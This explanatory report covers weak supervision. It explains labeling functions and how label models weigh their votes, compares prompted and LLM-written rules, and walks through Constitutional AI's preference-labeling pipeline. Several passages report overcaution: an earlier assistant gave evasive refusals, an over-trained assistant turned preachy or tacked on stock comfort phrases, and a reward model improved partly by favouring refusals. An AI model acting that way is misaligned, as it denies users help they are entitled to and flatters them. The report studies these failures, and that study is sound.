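# Written principles applied by language models as expert rules, compared with labeling functions

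## Labeling functions and how their votes are combined

Most machine learning systems learn from labeled examples, such as comments that someone has marked as spam or not spam, or X-rays that a radiologist has read. An expert can supply those labels one at a time, or write a rule that a machine applies to every example. From 2016 onward, most such rules were short programs called labeling functions, and a statistical model combined their error-prone votes into one label per example. More recently, developers have written rules as principles, which state in ordinary language what makes an output better or worse. They collect these principles in a constitution or a scoring rubric and have a language model judge outputs by them. This report covers labeling functions first because they are simpler and their mathematics is fully worked out.

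People write rules because there are too few experts to label every example by hand. A large model may need tens of thousands or even millions of labeled examples, and labeling one collection of X-rays can take a specialist months. Alexander Ratner, who developed labeling functions as a doctoral student with the computer scientist Christopher Ré, told Stanford's institute for human-centered AI that having experts label 10,000 data points by hand is "almost comical underutilization". A radiologist who marks an X-ray as suspicious has a reason, perhaps a jagged edge in a particular place, but the label doesn't record it. A rule records the reason and applies it to every other X-ray with the same edge, including future ones. If the definition of "suspicious" changes halfway through the project, the expert edits the rule instead of relabeling the X-rays.

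### Votes and abstentions

A labeling function is a short program that encodes one expert heuristic. It takes an example and returns either a label or an abstention. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) formally defines it as a function from inputs to the set of labels plus a symbol for abstention.

The tutorial for Snorkel, the open-source software that came out of Ratner's work, builds a spam filter for YouTube comments this way. One function votes "spam" on any comment in which "out" follows "check", since spammers often ask people to check out their channels. Another votes "not spam" when the word "song" appears, because people who mention the song are usually talking about the video. A third votes "not spam" on comments of fewer than five words, such as "cool video!". Each function abstains on comments that don't meet its condition.

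The option to abstain lets an expert use a clue that is useful only when present. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an analyst who searches television captions for interviews with Bernie Sanders. Sanders's name in the captions is good evidence of an interview, but its absence means little because hardly anyone repeats it after the introduction.

Three quantities describe how a labeling function behaves:

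- Coverage is the share of examples on which it votes.
- Accuracy is the share of its votes that are right, leaving abstentions out.
- Conflict is the share of examples on which it votes and at least one other function votes differently.

Labeling functions that cover more examples tend to be less accurate. In the tutorial, a function that looks for the word "check" covers 25.8% of the comments, and one that looks for the exact phrase "check out" covers 21.4%. Much of the difference is real spam ("Check my channel, please!"), but the broader rule also flags a viewer who writes "I'm only checking the views". The tutorial keeps a third version, which allows other words between "check" and "out" and covers 23.4%. Reading ten comments on which two versions of the rule differed revealed the false alarms.

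### Weighing the votes

The first function votes spam on the comment "Check out this song". The other two vote not spam, one because the comment contains the word "song" and the other because it has only four words. A majority vote therefore gives "not spam", which is sensible only if the three functions are equally trustworthy.

A label model replaces the equal votes with weighted ones. In the simplest version, from Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, each function has some fixed probability of voting at all and, when it votes, a fixed probability a of being right, whatever the true label. Write +1 for a spam vote, −1 for a vote of not spam and 0 for an abstention. A function with accuracy a is a/(1−a) times as likely to vote +1 on a spam comment as on a legitimate one, so a +1 multiplies the odds of spam by a/(1−a). A −1 divides the odds by the same amount. An abstention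 is equally likely either way and leaves them alone. If the functions err independently, these factors multiply, and their logarithms add:

log-odds of spam = prior log-odds + v₁·ln(a₁/(1−a₁)) + v₂·ln(a₂/(1−a₂)) + …

Here v is each function's vote, the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1−p)), and the prior log-odds measures how common spam is before any votes are counted.

Suppose the "check out" function is right 90% of the time, the other two are right 60% of the time, and half of all comments are spam, so the prior log-odds are zero. The first vote adds ln 9, or 2.197, and each of the others subtracts ln 1.5, or 0.405. The total is about 1.39, which corresponds to odds of four to one and a probability of 0.80 that the comment is spam, whereas a majority vote would label it not spam.

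With these accuracies, the two weak functions cannot outvote the strong one. They only change the confidence, which reaches 0.95 when all three agree. If all three voted on every comment, a majority vote would be right 79% of the time and the weighted vote 90%. The result also depends on the prior. If only one comment in ten were spam, the probability of spam would be just 0.31 when the strong function voted spam and both weak ones disagreed.

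The weights are older than labeling functions. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, trace them to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other way of combining votes makes fewer mistakes when voters err independently, their accuracies are known, and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. Berend and Kontorovich then showed that the error falls exponentially in a sum to which each voter contributes (a − ½)·ln(a/(1−a)), where a is the voter's accuracy. A function with accuracy 0.9 contributes 0.88, while one with accuracy 0.6 contributes only 0.04. Roughly forty independent functions with accuracy 0.6 must vote together to be right as often as a single function with accuracy 0.9.

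### Estimating accuracy without labels

All of this requires knowing how accurate each function is. Accuracy could be measured by comparing each function's votes with expert labels, but expert labels are scarce. The label model instead estimates the accuracies from how often the functions agree with one another.

Fu and colleagues give the simplest version of the argument. It uses three functions that vote +1 or −1 on every example, and an unobserved true label Y that is also +1 or −1. A function's vote times Y is +1 when the function is right and −1 when it is wrong. If the function is right with probability a, the average of that product is a − (1−a), or 2a − 1. This average, s, is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect function. Because Y² = 1, the product of two functions' votes equals the product of their two "vote times Y" terms. If the functions err independently, the average of this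 product, E₁₂, is s₁ × s₂. Computing E₁₂ requires only the votes, because the true label cancels out.

Three functions give three such averages, and three equations in three unknowns have a solution:

s₁ = √(E₁₂ × E₁₃ / E₂₃)

The functions with accuracies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 have s values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, so the averages should be E₁₂ = 0.16, E₁₃ = 0.16 and E₂₃ = 0.04. Without using any labels, the formula then gives √(0.0256/0.04) = 0.8 for the first function, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.9.

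The method needs a lot of unlabeled data. An average product of 0.16 means that two functions agree on 58% of examples, and 0.04 means that they agree on 52%, so the method has to distinguish between these two rates. With 1,000 examples, the random error in E₂₃ is about 0.03, nearly as large as E₂₃ itself. With 100,000, it is about 0.003. Using this much data is worthwhile because unlabeled examples are usually cheap. When there are more than three functions, Fu and colleagues compute the answer for every usable triplet and take the mean or median.

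If all three functions were wrong exactly as often as they are now right, every product in the equations would stay the same. The votes alone are therefore not enough to tell which case holds, so the method has to assume that the functions do better than chance on average.

The more demanding assumption is that the functions' errors are independent given the true label. Among comments that really are spam, and likewise among those that are not, a mistake by one function must not change the probability of a mistake by another. Real rule sets easily violate this. Every comment that sets off the "check out" function also sets off the "check" function, so their agreement is no evidence that either is right. In *Snorkel*, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2019) found that users often wrote such near-duplicates. Their software searches the votes for correlated pairs and adds the correlations to the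 model. Shared errors are a more serious problem when language models vote.

### From votes to a trained classifier

The label model outputs a probability for each example, and the final step is usually to train an ordinary classifier on those probabilities. A comment with a 0.80 probability of being spam then counts as four parts spam to one part not spam. The classifier uses the whole text, while the functions checked only for their keywords, so it can learn from clues that no expert wrote down. In one of the medical data sets in the Snorkel paper, a sentence reports myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, "presenting as weakness after magnesium administration". None of the 33 labeling functions voted on it, but a neural network trained on the functions' combined votes correctly identified magnesium as the cause.

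In the spam tutorial, a majority vote of ten functions reaches 84.0% accuracy on the test comments, the label model reaches 86.0%, and a simple classifier trained on the label model's output reaches 94.4%. Part of the classifier's gain comes from covering comments on which no function voted, where the other two methods guess at random. Snorkel describes this as a toy data set.

### What the method achieved

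The 2016 paper called the approach data programming. Its main theoretical result is that, under the model's assumptions, experts need to write only a fixed number of labeling functions. The trained classifier's error then falls as unlabeled examples are added, at the same rate as it normally would with hand-labeled examples.

Ratner and colleagues tested the idea on three tasks of extracting relations from text, in news, genomics and pharmacogenomics. Each project already had between 7 and 146 labeling functions, which its developers had arranged in a chain so that the first one to fire decided the label. Some of those chains had taken weeks or more of expert time to tune. Keeping the functions but replacing the chain with a label model raised the F1 score by an average of 2.34 points on a 100-point scale. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged cases that are right, and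 recall, the share of true cases found. The functions gave conflicting labels on only about 2% of examples in genomics and well under 1% in the other two tasks, so the gain probably came less from resolving conflicts than from giving doubtful labels less weight in training.

Three years later, the Snorkel paper reported on six applications. The table gives F1 for the first four tasks, area under the curve (how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones) for the X-rays, and accuracy for the tweets. In the text tasks, the earlier heuristic was a match against an existing database, except for the health records, where it was an older set of text patterns.

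| Task | Functions | Earlier heuristic | Classifier trained on equal votes | Classifier trained on label model | Classifier trained on hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions | 16 | 17.6 | 48.6 | 54.1 | – |
| Pain in health records | 24 | 72.2 | 80.9 | 81.4 | – |
| Chemicals causing disease | 33 | 29.4 | 42.0 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Spouses in the news | 11 | 15.4 | 52.8 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
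| Abnormal chest X-rays | 18 | – | 67.0 | 72.0 | 76.2 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 102 | – | 62.5 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

Weighting the votes helped on every task, by 0.5 to 5.5 points. On the text tasks, though, equal votes already gave most of the improvement over the earlier heuristics. That improvement came from having several varied rules and a classifier to generalize from them. Ratner and colleagues explain that weighting should help most when examples get a moderate number of votes. If few examples get more than one vote, there is little to weigh, and if most get many votes, a plain majority is nearly always right already.

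The often repeated figure that experts build models 2.8 times faster with Snorkel comes from a user study in the same paper. Fifteen biomedical researchers invited to a workshop spent a seven-hour day learning the software, including 2.5 hours writing functions to find married couples in news articles. For comparison, the team trained models on random batches of 2,500 crowdworker labels, each batch equal to about seven hours of work at ten seconds per label. The participants' models averaged 30.4 F1, compared with 20.9 for the models trained on crowdworker labels, and 8 of the 14 participants with reported scores matched or beat the latter. Participants wrote a median of ten functions, typically two lines long.

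That is a good result for a first day, but it shows less than it seems to. The factor of 2.8 is seven hours divided by 2.5 hours, which leaves out the time spent on instruction. The task required no biomedical knowledge, so the study measured how quickly people learn to write rules and revealed little about what an expert's knowledge adds. Scores also varied widely, from 12.0 to 48.7. The weakest participants tended to write rules that recognized couples and too few that recognized people who were not couples.

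Later work has been more critical of the method. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that the best-performing systems of this kind relied on a clean, hand-labeled validation set to choose their settings, and did no better than the raw votes without one. When clean labels were available, training on them directly usually worked better. On most of the eight data sets, more than about ten clean examples per class were enough to beat these systems.

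Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, confirmed this for the older benchmarks, where fewer than 200 hand labels were enough to match the rules on four of six tasks, and argued that those benchmarks were too easy. On a banking data set with 77 kinds of customer request, matching the rules took more than 1,000 hand labels. On a task about chemicals and proteins, rewriting some of the rules with advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience raised the number of hand labels needed to match them from about 800 to about 1,600. Changing the label model had much less effect, so the quality of the rules seems to matter more than how sophisticated the method for combining their votes is. Plain majority vote and the Dawid-Skene method, a 1979 technique for estimating observers' error rates, performed best of the label models tested.

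Label models are still used, and their inputs increasingly come from language models. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, looked for wrong answers in a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can turn questions into database queries. Four language models each wrote a query for every question, labeling functions compared these queries with the official answer, and a label model combined the votes, with no human labels in training. On 298 hand-checked tasks, the full system reached an F1 of 0.919 (the maximum is 1), against 0.890 for a majority vote of the four models. The label model doesn't account for all of this gain, because the system also learned which language model to trust on which type of query.

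A rule's verdicts can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Because people can't score millions of outputs by hand, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, on a smaller set of earlier judgments and use the scores it predicts as the reward.

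## Rules written as questions to a language model

A labeling function written in code can test only what a program can detect. An expert may notice that spam comments usually ask the reader to do something. To turn that into code, she has to list the ways of asking ("subscribe", "click here", "visit my page"), and the list will never be complete. Smith, Fries and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models in the Loop*, instead ask a language model, "Does the following comment ask the reader to do something?"

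### From code to question

A prompted labeling function has two parts. The prompt template is the question, with a blank for the text of each example. The label map turns the model's answer into a vote. Here "yes" becomes a vote for spam and any other answer becomes an abstention, because plenty of spam doesn't ask for anything. The later steps stay the same, with a label model weighing the votes and an ordinary classifier learning from the result. That classifier can be small and use little compute, since it runs without the language model.

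Smith and colleagues translated existing coded functions into questions. One of these functions helps to decide whether a news article describes two people as married. It looks for words for relatives between the two names and, if it finds one, votes that the two are not a couple. Slightly rewritten, the code is:

```python
RELATIVES = {"aunt", "brother", "daughter", "father",
             "mother", "sister", "son", "uncle"}

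def family_rule(example):
    if any(word in RELATIVES for word in example.words_between_names):
        return NOT_MARRIED
    return ABSTAIN
```

The prompted version is "Are Person 1 and Person 2 family members?", with "yes" mapped to "not married" and "no" to an abstention.

The question covers cousins and grandparents, whom the list leaves out. But husbands and wives are family members too, so a model that answers the question correctly will vote against real couples. The list avoids this mistake because it doesn't include "husband" or "wife".

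The "check out" rule from the spam task shows the trade-off. The coded version is a regular expression, a pattern that a program matches against text. It had 100% precision and 45% recall. The prompted version is the question "Does the following comment contain the words 'check out'?" When T0++, an open model with 11 billion parameters, answered it, precision was 76% and recall was 58%.

In a batch with 100 spam comments, the pattern catches 45 and flags nothing legitimate. The question catches 58 but also flags about 18 legitimate comments, for a precision of 76%. Switching from the pattern to the question therefore catches 13 more spam comments and adds about 18 false alarms, which is a poor trade for a rule used alone. It can be a good trade when other labeling functions also vote, because a vote that is right 76% of the time multiplies the odds of spam by only about three, and other votes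 can overturn it.

The model also catches comments that mean something like "check out" without using the phrase. The pattern missed these, and a model that applied the question literally would have missed them too. But applying the question loosely also causes misfires, which are answers that the rule's author would reject on seeing the case. Some misfires occur on comments that the pattern would never match.

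### Many narrow questions against one broad one

Smith and colleagues compared three ways of labeling a classifier's training data: one direct question, such as "Is the following comment spam?"; the full set of prompted functions; and the original coded functions. The table gives the resulting classifiers' scores when T0++ answered the questions.

| Task | Functions | One direct question | Prompted functions | Coded functions |
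|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube spam (accuracy) | 10 | 58.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 |
| SMS spam (F1) | 73 | 83.2 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| Married couples in the news (F1) | 9 | 41.5 | 62.9 | 37.9 |

The direct question did badly on YouTube comments, probably because what counts as spam depends on the site. A link to a music video may be spam on a news page but normal on a video page. The ten narrower questions supply that local knowledge. On the marriage task, the table makes the narrower questions look better than they were. The direct question scored 63.0 when its answers were used as the final verdicts, and fell to 41.5 only when a classifier was trained on them. Splitting a judgment into several questions seems to help more with vague concepts like spam than with clear ones like marriage.

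Code scored slightly higher on two of the three tasks. The gap on SMS messages is smaller than the variation between training runs. The gap on YouTube depends on a calibration step. The researchers gave the model empty inputs such as "N/A" to measure its bias toward "yes" or "no", then corrected for that bias. Without calibration, the prompted functions scored 95.4 on YouTube, slightly above the code, but only 44.9 on the marriage task. The test may also understate how well questions can work, because every question was translated from a rule that someone had found easy to code, such as the 73 SMS rules, which were lists of keywords.

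Weaker models often failed. Three models from OpenAI's InstructGPT family scored between 23.6 and 65.7 on SMS messages after calibration. For many questions, the two smallest gave the same answer for every example.

Smith and colleagues ran these tests in early 2022, and much stronger models have since appeared. Two later tests asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for labels directly. Zhang and colleagues found it weak on tasks that need specialist knowledge, including one about chemicals and proteins, and *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) reports the same weakness on that task. We can't infer much from either result about the models of late 2026. Researchers still treat prompts as labeling functions, and *CARE* (2026) treats each prompt or model as one noisy function whose votes need weighing. The most informative recent comparisons are between language models that judge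 directly and programs written by language models.

### Language models that write the code

A language model can write a labeling function that then runs without the model. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *ScriptoriumWS*, first presented in 2023, using Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. Codex received only a basic description of the YouTube task and wrote a function that votes "spam" on any comment containing "subscribe", "like", "share", "comment" or "watch", and "not spam" on everything else. The function never abstains, and it would label the comment "I like this song" as spam.

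On average, functions from such bare prompts labeled 59% of comments and were right 65% of the time, while the hand-written functions labeled 17% and were right 83% of the time. When the researchers added hints from the hand-written rules, such as that spammers mention "my channel", the generated functions' accuracy rose to 80% and their coverage barely changed. Codex wrote the code, but much of the accuracy still depended on the expert's knowledge. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with GPT-4o, whose functions had higher coverage than the experts' and generally lower precision.

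Keyword rules can miss text that doesn't contain their keywords, whether a person or a language model writes them. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* describes a Yelp review complaining that a business had closed to the public while its storefront still advertised opening hours. Two earlier systems had used language models to write labeling functions for Yelp reviews, but none of those functions labeled this one. One function that the researchers inspected looked for phrases such as "rude staff" and "terrible".

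Two 2026 studies tested the approach with much stronger models. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 programs that score a response on qualities such as logical coherence. To compare two responses, each program scores both and abstains if the scores are too close. A label model then combines the outputs of the most accurate programs, fewer than twenty per data set. Across five data sets, the programs picked the preferred response 78.1% of the time, against 85.7% for GPT-5 in its thinking mode. The programs matched an open model with 13 billion parameters and ran 47 times as fast. When they passed their uncertain cases to a model with 7 billion parameters, the combination did better than either part alone. Its accuracy was 5% higher than that model's, and it ran 2.9 times as fast.

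*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) used documents that trained human assessors had graded for relevance to search topics. Claude Opus 5.5 read the assessors' guidelines and wrote three programs per topic to grade the documents. The final grade was the average of the three programs' grades, rounded down. Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the same documents directly. The study measured agreement with the assessors by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

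| Collection | Programs | Direct judge | Programs, 16 graded examples per topic | Direct judge, same examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages, 2019 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Web passages, 2020 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Web passages, 2021 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Web passages, 2022 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Web passages, 2023 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Robust04 (long documents) | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
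| Coronavirus research | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

For short passages and short queries, code written by a strong model roughly matches a strong model's direct judgment, and a few graded examples help the code more than they help direct judgment. Direct judgment is still better for long documents and detailed topics. The code did far worse when one program covered all topics or when GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, wrote it. *ExecRubrics* (2026) similarly turns each written criterion in a rubric into a scoring program.

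### Code and question compared

| Property | Rule in code | Rule as a question |
|---|---|---|
| What it can express | Words, patterns, counts, database lookups | Also intent, paraphrase and implication |
| Repeatability | Same verdict on every run | Verdict can change with the wording or the model |
| Cost | Mostly in the writing | One model call per example, repeated after each edit |
| Abstention | Whenever the condition fails | Only where the label map provides for it |
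| Inspection | Every step is visible to someone who reads code | Anyone can read the rule, but not how the model applies it |
| Source of an error | The code | The wording, or the model's reading of it |

The cost of querying a model grows with the number of questions and examples. On the SMS task, asking 73 questions about each of 4,571 messages took 333,683 queries. Smith and colleagues put the price at $73 with a mid-sized GPT-3 model and $729 with the largest, which they left out of the study because of its cost. In *Codifying the Judge*, labeling 20,000 pairs of responses with GPT-4 cost an estimated $364, while writing 80 programs to do the same job cost about $7. Querying the model directly is cheaper for small jobs. At October 2026 prices, Agichtein and colleagues' programs cost $0.17 to $0.49 per topic, and they were cheaper than having a model judge each document directly only when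 a topic had more than about 200 to 350 documents.

Smith and colleagues point out that a question's verdicts may improve as language models do. The verdicts can therefore change even when nobody has edited the rule. A saved program keeps giving the same verdicts, although a language model asked to write it again will produce a somewhat different program.

Letting functions abstain can improve the final classifier. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* reports that the classifier's F1 on YouTube comments fell from 0.870 to 0.782 when every function had to vote on every example. A yes-or-no question tends to produce a vote on every example, so its writer has to decide which answers are too weak to count.

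The largest difference between a coded rule and a question is how easily someone can trace an error. A misfire is a specification error if the judge follows the rule but the rule is wrong or incomplete, and an application error if the judge departs from the rule. A computer executes code exactly as written, so a coded rule's misfires are specification errors, and someone can find the line responsible. A question put to a language model can misfire in either way, and the wrong vote looks the same in both cases. If the family question produces a vote against a married couple, the model may have misread the article, or it may have correctly answered a badly worded question.

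Agichtein and colleagues give one example where the programs failed and Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded, and one where the reverse happened. For the query "what is cold bridging", every program searched for the phrases "cold bridge", "heat bridge" or "thermal bridge". A relevant passage instead told readers to think of anything in a wall that isn't insulation "as a bridge", so the programs graded it irrelevant. Sonnet gave it the same grade as the human assessor. For "what is the name of a baby nurse", Sonnet gave a fairly high grade to a passage saying that the name Fatima means "baby's nurse", while the programs and the assessor rejected the passage. The programs' error can be explained by reading their code, but the cause of Sonnet's error can only be guessed.

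Finding the fault in a rule doesn't guarantee a better rule. Agichtein and colleagues tried four ways of correcting their programs from labeled errors, and none improved agreement on new passages. Huang, Qiu and Sala had more success correcting programs that favored heavily formatted responses. After a coding agent removed the bonuses for bullets and numbered lists, adding formatting could change 14% of verdicts, down from 23%. But the formatted response won 53% of the time after the edit, up from 49%. Code also isn't always easy to read. The median search program was about 70 lines long, and the study did not measure how well people can check such programs.

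### Where coded functions are still used

Coded functions are still used where there is a lot of data and much of the evidence is already in databases. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (Vasudevan, 2025) describes ten functions that experts at LinkedIn wrote to catch badly mismatched results in job search. One checks that a job's seniority is within one level of the user's. Another looks up whether the job's industry fits the title in the query. Annotators labeled 4,500 search results, and the system set each function's weight from those labels instead of inferring it from how often the functions agree. This takes few labels, since about 400 are enough to estimate, to within five percentage points, how often a function votes a given way.

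The functions then relabeled the hundreds of millions of records that train LinkedIn's ranking model. After deployment, positive ratings from recruiters rose 11%, and mismatches fell 9% to 15%. The recruiters' ratings are the stronger evidence, because the measure of mismatches is also a set of rules. Vasudevan left the use of language models as labeling functions to future work, saying that general-purpose models still struggled with complex judgments of search relevance.

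Code also suits checks that have an exact answer. In Zhou and colleagues' audit of database benchmarks, some functions check that a question beginning "how many" leads to a query that counts, or that a request for the "top N" leads to one that limits the number of results. For the full development sets of two widely used benchmarks, the system estimated that 37% of the official answers in one and 27% in the other were wrong.

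Other developers have dropped labeling functions altogether. *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026) describes a search for references to data sets in humanitarian reports, where whether a phrase names a data set depends on the surrounding text. One model proposes candidates, and a frontier language model judges each in context. People still hand-labeled the gold set used to check the final results.

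## Constitutions: from a short list of principles to a preference dataset

A prompted labeling function checks one feature of a text, such as whether two people in it are related. A principle is broader, and its author intends it to cover cases she hasn't seen. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a language model apply 16 such principles to 182,831 pairs of responses, then used its judgments to train an assistant. They worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and called their list of principles a constitution.

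"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes a method for training an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain why. An earlier assistant, trained on crowdworkers' judgments, had often replied "I can't answer that" because the crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. The new method used no human labels for harmfulness, though people still labeled responses for helpfulness.

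In the first stage of training, a model answers a harmful request, then critiques and rewrites its answer four times, each time using a randomly drawn principle. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on the rewrites produces the assistant used in the feedback stage.

### From two responses to a label

The feedback stage is a labeling pipeline:

1. The assistant writes two responses to a prompt meant to provoke harmful behavior.
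2. The software draws one of the 16 principles at random. One of them favors whatever "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say.
3. A separate language model acts as the judge. It receives the conversation, the principle, the two responses marked (A) and (B), and a few worked examples, and has to complete the phrase "The answer is:".
4. The software reads off the probabilities that the judge assigns to (A) and (B) and rescales them to add up to 1. If they are 0.48 and 0.12, the label is 0.8 in favor of A.
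5. A preference model, which is a reward model trained on comparisons, learns to predict these labels along with the human ones for helpfulness.
6. Reinforcement learning trains the assistant on more prompts, with the preference model's scores as the reward.

Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model wrote the other 140,335. Each prompt yielded one comparison. The preference model trained on these 182,831 machine-labeled harmlessness comparisons and 135,296 human-labeled helpfulness comparisons, so the judge labeled 57% of its training data. The judge applied each principle to about 11,400 comparisons. Reinforcement learning then used roughly 1.28 million prompts without the judge or the constitution, so the principles affected the assistant only through what the preference model had learned from the labels.

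In head-to-head tests, crowdworkers found the resulting assistant more harmless than an older one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, an instruction that the people who labeled the older assistant's training data never received. Some of the advantage therefore comes from this change in what counted as a good answer, and the experiment can't separate that part from the effect of replacing human labelers with a model judge.

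### Soft, hard and clamped labels

The label in step 4 is soft, meaning that it keeps the judge's uncertainty. A hard label would round 0.8 up to 1. To see why this matters, let the preference model give the two responses scores r_A and r_B. It then predicts that A is the better one with probability

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If a label gives a probability p that A is preferred, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(p/(1−p)), the same log-odds that appeared in the label model.

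| Label in favor of A | Score gap that fits it best |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 1 (hard label) | No finite gap is large enough |

Hard labels push the scores apart without limit, even for pairs that the judge scored nearly equal. Bai and colleagues report that soft labels gave "much better results", but don't quantify the improvement. They suspect that soft labels worked because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time.

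The judge's probabilities are less well calibrated when it reasons before it answers. Writing out its reasoning made the judge more accurate on a test of 438 comparisons. But the judge usually states its choice in the reasoning, so the probability that follows is close to 0 or 1. Averaging over several separate chains of reasoning would restore a soft label, but would take several times as much compute. The researchers instead clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range. Clamping to 20–80% helped slightly, and clamping to 40–60% helped more. Without clamping, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

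With the tighter range, a label of 0.99 becomes 0.60, and the best-fitting gap shrinks from 4.60 to 0.41. A label model also gives a weight of 0.41 to a labeling function with 60% accuracy, so the clamp in effect treats every confident verdict as the vote of a weak labeling function. The researchers chose this range by trying several and looking at the results, whereas a label model would estimate the accuracy from the votes.

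### Equal weights and no abstentions

Because the software draws principles at random, the preference model is trained on similar pairs judged under different principles and learns something close to the average judgment, with all 16 principles weighted equally. Bai and colleagues found that the random draws made the model's scores more robust than using one principle throughout.

A label model would weight the principles by accuracy, which it infers from how often they agree, but no two principles in this dataset were applied to the same pair. Judging every pair under three principles would provide the missing agreement rates but triple the number of calls to the judge. Without these weights, a principle that usually led the judge to pick the worse response would have counted as much as the best one. Choosing the most helpful, honest and harmless response also got extra weight as a criterion,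 because two of the 16 principles state it in different words.

The principles also can't abstain. One of them asks the judge to compare the responses for toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias. This is little help in choosing between two polite answers about a neighbor's wifi password, but the judge must still pick A or B. A label of 0.5 differs from an abstention because it trains the preference model to score the two responses equally, even if one gives away the password. A labeling function that abstained would have no effect on the pair's label.

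Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, ran into this problem when they asked Llama3-70B, an open model, whether a response followed each of 100 safety rules, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. When a rule was irrelevant to the conversation, such as a rule on animal protection applied to a question about cybercrime, the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" fluctuated. The researchers don't report by how much.

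They added a third answer, "Irrelevant", and changed the score to P(Yes) − P(No). Suppose an irrelevant rule gets 60% "Yes" for one response and 40% for the other. Under the old score, the first response wins by 0.2. If "Irrelevant" now takes 90% of the probability and "Yes" and "No" split the rest in the same proportions as before, the two scores are 0.02 and −0.02, and the lead shrinks to 0.04. The new score therefore works as a partial abstention that grows stronger as the judge becomes surer that the rule doesn't apply.

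It doesn't always work. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants topics for a short video about pets, and the two lists of suggestions differ by 0.53 on a rule about privacy, on a scale from −1 to 1. One list mentions pet cameras, which might explain the difference, but privacy is a strange reason to prefer one list of pet topics over another.

Li and colleagues also replaced the random draw with a small model. For each pair of responses, it picks the five rules on which the two are likely to differ most, with a bonus for rules close to the prompt's subject. The judge scores both responses on those five rules, and the one with the higher average is preferred. They then trained an existing reward model further on 1,000 comparisons labeled this way. The table shows how often, in percent, several versions preferred the right response on a safety benchmark.

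| Source of the labels | Overall | Questions a model should refuse | Harmless questions that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original reward model) | 92.7 | 77.2 | 96.4 |
| Five random rules | 93.3 | 79.9 | 95.4 |
| All 100 rules | 93.9 | 81.6 | 95.6 |
| GPT-4, without rules | 93.4 | 79.4 | 96.0 |
| Five selected rules | 95.1 | 91.2 | 93.2 |

Selecting rules beat drawing them at random by 1.8 points overall. Most of the gain came from one set of 136 questions that a model should refuse, and the score on harmless questions fell, so the gain came partly from the new reward model scoring refusals higher in general. The choice of five rules also looks tuned to the benchmark. In a separate comparison, five rules scored 94.9, while the seven other numbers tested, from 1 to 100, scored between 93.6 and 94.2.

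### The assistant that comforted everyone

When Bai and colleagues trained the assistant for too long with the 2022 constitution, it became overly harsh toward people who sent harmful prompts, or it added stock phrases of comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one version correctly rejected the idea, then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are," and offered to listen.

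Several principles probably contributed. They favor the response that is more friendly, thoughtful or cordial, and a sentence of comfort can decide a close comparison under any of them. A judge that prefers the comforting response is then following the principle as written, which would make this a specification error. A kind sentence is unobjectionable in a single comparison, but it became a fault when the assistant learned to add the same one to most of its answers.

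The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction. Three of the 16 published principles do this, including one against responses that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". Because principles were drawn at random, those three were used for about 19% of the labels. The researchers report that the rewriting seemed to improve behavior, but they give no measurement.

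### General and specific principles

A constitution can be one broad sentence or a hundred narrow ones. When Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles in the critique-and-revision stage, the harmlessness of the revised answers hardly changed. They expected a longer list to make the answers more varied, but didn't measure that.

A year later, Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested the question more directly. One of its constitutions had a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models trained on it became harmless assistants that expressed no desire for power, although the principle doesn't mention power. More detailed constitutions still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm. The table above also suggests that a long list adds little by itself, since labels from all 100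 rules scored only half a point higher than labels from GPT-4 without any rules. However, a different model did the judging, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

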